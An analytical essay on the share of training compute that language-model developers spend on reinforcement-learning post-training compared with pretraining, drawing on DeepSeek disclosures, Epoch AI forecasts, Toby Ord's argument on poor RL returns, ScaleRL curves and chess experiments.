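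The general model writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of the relevant specialist. If the two models are the same size, this takes the same 10N FLOP per token as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, with the specialist processing each answer in place of the reference copy. But it should need many fewer answers, because training gives a signal on every token instead of one reward for a whole answer.

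Suppose a developer trains ten specialists, each with reinforcement learning equal to 1 percent of pretraining compute, and then combines them using another 0.5 percent. The post-training share is 0.5 percent if only the last run counts, and 10.5 percent if the specialists count too. The second figure is more sensible here because the developer trained the specialists only to combine them, but a developer could accurately report the first.

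MAI-Thinking-1's share is also hard to calculate because some of its reinforcement learning took place on earlier versions of the pretrained model. When a newer version was ready, or when a run became unstable and collapsed, Microsoft AI fine-tuned a pretrained model on about a million reasoning examples from the earlier training and continued from there. The final model kept much of what earlier models had learned in the abandoned runs. Counting only the last unbroken run would leave out most of that training, but counting every run would include reinforcement learning on models whose pretraining isn't in the denominator.

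### The closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable figures for their reasoning models. OpenAI has shown how o3's training compute compared with o1's, but hasn't given absolute amounts. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it claimed to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, and that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1's $294,000 falls within that range. As Epoch AI cautions, Amodei may not have had any particular model in mind, and he was presumably guessing about other companies from Anthropic's own results.

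## How a start near one percent shaped the later growth

A developer whose post-training takes one percent of pretraining compute can multiply it many times before the total changes much. With pretraining at 100 units and post-training at 1, the total grows as follows:

| Post-training | Total | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

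When post-training compute starts at one percent of pretraining, a tenfold rise adds 9 percent to the total, and a hundredfold rise roughly doubles it. After that, post-training makes up most of the budget and can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

Post-training compute can grow by roughly the inverse of its starting share before it matches pretraining compute, which is a hundredfold from one percent and a thousandfold from 0.1 percent. If it grows tenfold every four months from a share s, it equals pretraining compute after 4 × log₁₀(1/s) months. This takes longer if pretraining compute grows too. The last column assumes that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year.

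| Starting share | Months to equality, pretraining constant | Months to equality, pretraining growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 | 15 |
| 0.3% | 10 | 13 |
| 1% | 8 | 10 |
| 5.5% (DeepSeek-R1, in GPU-hours) | 5 | 6 |

A tenfold error in the one percent baseline shifts the start of the slowdown in post-training compute growth by four or five months. The slowdown is large whatever the baseline, because at fourfold growth a year, a tenfold rise takes about 20 months instead of four.

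### Epoch AI's forecasts of 2025

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year" if it kept growing tenfold every few months. Its growth would then slow to the rate for training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

The tenfold rate came from a chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, four months after o1's release. The chart showed o3 with ten times o1's training compute, but the presenters did not explain what the axis measured. Epoch AI inferred that it measures only reinforcement learning compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart solves about a quarter of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would hardly be possible if the axis measured total training compute.

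The starting level was harder to establish. Epoch AI relied mainly on its estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and on Amodei's remark that early spending was $1 million or less. Amodei also said companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI converted hundreds of millions of dollars to more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs at the time, and concluded that reasoning training was probably not many orders of magnitude below that.

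R1-Zero's published settings suggest that its training used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thirtieth of the R1 estimate. If compute grows tenfold every four months, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 15 months from this lower figure, compared with nine from the R1 estimate. The lower figure doesn't refute the forecast, because OpenAI's models may have used far more compute than DeepSeek's, but it removes the forecast's best-documented starting point. Epoch AI also warned that growth could stall sooner if developers ran out of suitable problems, or if they needed many parallel experiments for each successful run.

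Epoch AI's September 2025 article explained why developers put their extra compute into post-training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 used $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, so tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million. Epoch AI considered tripling post-training at least as useful once reasoning methods were available.

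Epoch AI also estimated that these methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold. A developer could then match the original model with $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million, and the same $2 million of post-training. The post-training share would rise from 1 to 10 percent, so a rising share can come from less pretraining as well as from more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, but it believes OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, post-training a smaller model heavily and using less total training compute than for GPT-4.5.

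The September article again predicted that the rapid growth would last little more than a year. It also predicted that the next flagship, GPT-6, would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### The forecasts compared with 2026

xAI's claim that Grok 4 had reached equality came only two months after the first forecast, but no outsider has confirmed it. The spending did not bring a clear lead either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

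DeepSeek's disclosures show slower growth than tenfold every four months. Its post-training rose from 0.19 percent of pretraining in December 2024 to more than 10 percent a year later, at least a 53-fold increase. Tenfold growth every four months would have raised the share a thousandfold, to 190 percent. Much of DeepSeek's rise came in a single jump, since R1 had already reached 5.5 percent in January 2025.

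According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a code editor, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model. The article generalizes this to frontier laboratories, but one specialized model is not enough evidence for that, especially if its base model took much less compute to pretrain than a frontier model.

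OpenAI does not publish how it splits compute between pretraining and post-training, but there is also some evidence about its pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that post-training alone therefore drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. If so, pretraining compute stayed constant while reinforcement learning compute grew, and the faster column of the table applies.

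OpenAI later released measurements of how well its base models predict text. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter commentary, the scores changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and then clearly improved from GPT-5.3 onwards. That agrees with SemiAnalysis's account, and with Epoch AI's expectation that OpenAI would return to larger pretraining runs. But better prediction can come from better methods as well as more compute. The models also split text into tokens differently, which affects the scores, and OpenAI admits that it tested them on little text.

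Post-training has become expensive. In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that complete frontier post-training is quickly moving out of reach for groups with modest resources, as pretraining did around the start of 2023.

The forecasts accounted for shortages of compute, data and time, but not for a deliberate slowdown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Its largest planned training run was also on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, dates the restart to August 28. At tenfold every four months, two weeks of growth is only about 30 percent, so a two-week pause would barely have shifted the date of equality.

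### Ord's case for a one-time gain

The low start may also have made reinforcement learning look more productive than it is. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that it gives poor returns on compute, and that developers could accept those returns only because the first increases added almost nothing to total training compute.

Ord, of the University of Oxford, begins with two charts from the launch of o1. One shows AIME accuracy rising with reinforcement learning compute, and the other with the compute the model uses to answer. About a hundred times more compute per answer raised accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while about a hundred times more training compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Because the training line is about half as steep, Ord concludes that a rise from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning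 compute.

The o3 chart is consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase in training raised the models' scores from about 26 to 88 percent. Ord also finds that o3 matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens. If o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, that increase had about the same effect as making answers three times as long.

Ord then compares this with pretraining. Two earlier studies estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth a thousandfold increase in compute per answer. If matching each tenfold increase in compute per answer takes a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, then matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the typical step between GPT generations, would take a millionfold increase. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay by Ord,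 puts the growth in pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million.

While reinforcement learning was small, it could grow tenfold and add little to total training compute. In Ord's example, going from o1 to o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining. A company with many users would rather use a tenth more compute for training than triple the tokens in every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, however, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point. He expected one or two more jumps, of 10 or 100 times, before reinforcement learning stopped being inexpensive to scale.

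Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute had by then grown about a millionfold while total training compute had at most doubled. Both can be true only if reinforcement learning started at about a millionth of pretraining compute, or 0.0001 percent. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning already used hundreds of times that share, even excluding the pretraining data mixed into it. Ord's starting point must therefore be an early reasoning experiment rather than the post-training of a finished assistant. Starting from the one percent estimate for post-training, the rise to equality with pretraining is closer to a hundredfold. He also argues that much of the benefit came from models learning to use longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one comparison of Anthropic's models, which companies must pay to generate each time a model answers.

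### How much weight the slopes can bear

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's data is thin because the slopes come from a few points on charts without absolute numbers, and small differences in reading them change the estimates a lot. Ord's own endpoints for the first chart give 33 points per hundredfold increase, so a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times more training instead of 10,000. The endpoints for o3 give about 7,400.

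The low start may have made those slopes worse. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total. Developers have probably improved their methods since, and they have also spent much of their effort on tasks outside mathematics and code, which these charts don't measure.

Ord connects the poor returns with how little a model learns from a single reward, which provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as predicting the next token. A constant disadvantage would shift the curve sideways without flattening it. The curve flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training, which could happen if answers get longer. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times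 more steps. That alone halves the slope on a logarithmic scale. A developer could avoid part of this by limiting the length of answers.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that giving a model more compute per answer is often the cheaper way to improve results on a task it can already do, but disagrees about how long the extra cost lasts. To score about 27 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, though benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models responsible for part of that trend. It adds that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of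 thinking time.

None of these replies changes how much compute further scaling would take. Even if reinforcement learning were twice as productive as Ord thinks, increasing its compute tenfold from a level equal to pretraining would still multiply total training compute by 5.5.

### ScaleRL's saturating curves

The largest public study of the question measured returns directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practiced mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Its success rate R after compute C followed an S-shaped curve:

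R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the middle of the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The actual results closely followed the prediction, and a run on a larger mixture-of-experts model gave a similar match. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which did not follow the curve reliably.

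The ceiling depended on the training method. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss function also raised it considerably. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who tested only short runs could have chosen the wrong one. The recommended recipe, ScaleRL, combines the choices that worked best.

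The last part of the growth looks much less worthwhile on the saturating curve. In the following example, which uses invented values, B = 1 and reinforcement learning achieves half of its possible gain with one percent as much compute as pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Part of the possible gain | Increase in total training compute over the row above |
|---|---|---|
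| 0.1% | 9% | |
| 1% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 100% | 99% | 82% |

In this example, raising post-training compute from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute increases total compute by 9 percent and brings 41 percentage points of the possible gain. Raising it from 10 to 100 percent increases total compute by 82 percent and brings another 8 points. A developer would therefore stop well before post-training compute equaled pretraining compute.

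The curve describes only one model and one set of problems. In these experiments, more compute meant training again on the same roughly 53,000 problems. New problems or a stronger base model can raise the ceiling, and developers have used both. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that returns depend on both total compute and how well the problems suit the base model. It recommends using more problems when the budget allows few training steps, and making more attempts at each problem as the number of steps grows. A single rate for converting reinforcement learning compute into performance, like the one Ord derives, is therefore unlikely to hold for every model and set of problems.

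The curves level off, unlike those for human preferences, where Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually falls as a model trains against a learned reward. When a program checks the answers, training for too long mostly wastes compute.

### The best split in small chess models

Whether one percent was too little depends on what the same compute would have achieved in pretraining. Shen and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by training small language models on chess from scratch, which made it practical to vary both pretraining and post-training.

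The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. They first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, which were encoded with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, the researchers trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward only if every move matched the solution.

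For four model sizes, Shen and colleagues saved 8 to 11 versions from different points in pretraining and put each through the later stages to see which gave the best result for a fixed amount of total compute. Starting from an early version leaves more compute for reinforcement learning, but the model begins that stage knowing less chess.

At small budgets, more pretraining was the better choice because starting reinforcement learning early didn't make up for the weaker model. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share went from 5 to 32 percent of total compute, or from about 5 to 47 percent of pretraining compute.

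The team also fitted a formula to the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the success rate on puzzles, L is the model's error in predicting human moves after pretraining, C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C_RL adds the same number of points, g, which depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T. Pretraining therefore gives the model a better start and makes it gain faster from reinforcement learning. When the researchers used the formula to choose the model size as well, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million.

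These percentages apply when the model has one attempt at each puzzle. When it had 16 attempts and only one had to succeed, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often the better use of compute.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that had started below 5 percent, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The results on easy puzzles fit the idea behind LIMA, that post-training draws out what the model learned in pretraining, but the gains for unlikely correct moves fit it less well.

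Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work in mathematics, using 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Longer pretraining again led to better results and faster gains from reinforcement learning. This supports the form of the relationship but not the chess percentages, which they warn against using as predictions for language models. Chess has a tiny vocabulary and requires no general knowledge, and the trend could change in models above a billion parameters.

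### Whether one percent was once a sensible share

A simplified calculation shows what would make one percent the best choice. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds p points to a model's performance, and each tenfold increase in post-training adds r. With a fixed total, moving compute between the stages stops helping when

C_post / C_pre = r / p

Setting post-training compute at one percent of pretraining compute is then right only if a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 100 times as many points as a tenfold increase in post-training compute.

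Even Ord's pessimistic figures imply a best post-training share far above one percent. If a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning equals a hundredfold increase in pretraining, r is a third of p, and the best share is 33 percent of pretraining compute, or a quarter of the total. That falls within Shen and colleagues' fitted range, though probably by chance. Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training is at least as useful as tripling pretraining, which makes r at least as large as p and the best share 100 percent of pretraining compute or more. Developers at one percent were therefore far from the best split once they had checkable rewards, and one would expect rapid growth, however steep the curve turned out to be.

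The calculation gives a different answer for RLHF. A developer should stop near the point where the reward model stops being reliable, whatever share of pretraining compute that is. If pretraining compute doubles while the number of human comparisons stays the same, the best share may well fall. A low share was sensible for a developer in 2022 with a fixed reward model and expensive labels.

The chess experiment can't confirm this, because its rewards had none of the weaknesses that limited RLHF. Each puzzle has one accepted solution, which a program can check with very little computation, so nobody had to pay for comparisons and the models could not raise their scores by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Chess also has no counterpart to tone, tact or helpfulness, which the early assistants learned from people's comparisons.

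It is less clear that one percent was enough for mathematics and code, where developers could have used checkable rewards earlier. The lowest share reported for the 20-million-parameter chess model was 5 percent of the total, which is more than developers typically used for all post-training of the assistants of 2022 to 2024. But Shen and colleagues also found that weakly pretrained models gained little from practice, and their experiment doesn't show whether a model of GPT-3's ability was already strong enough.
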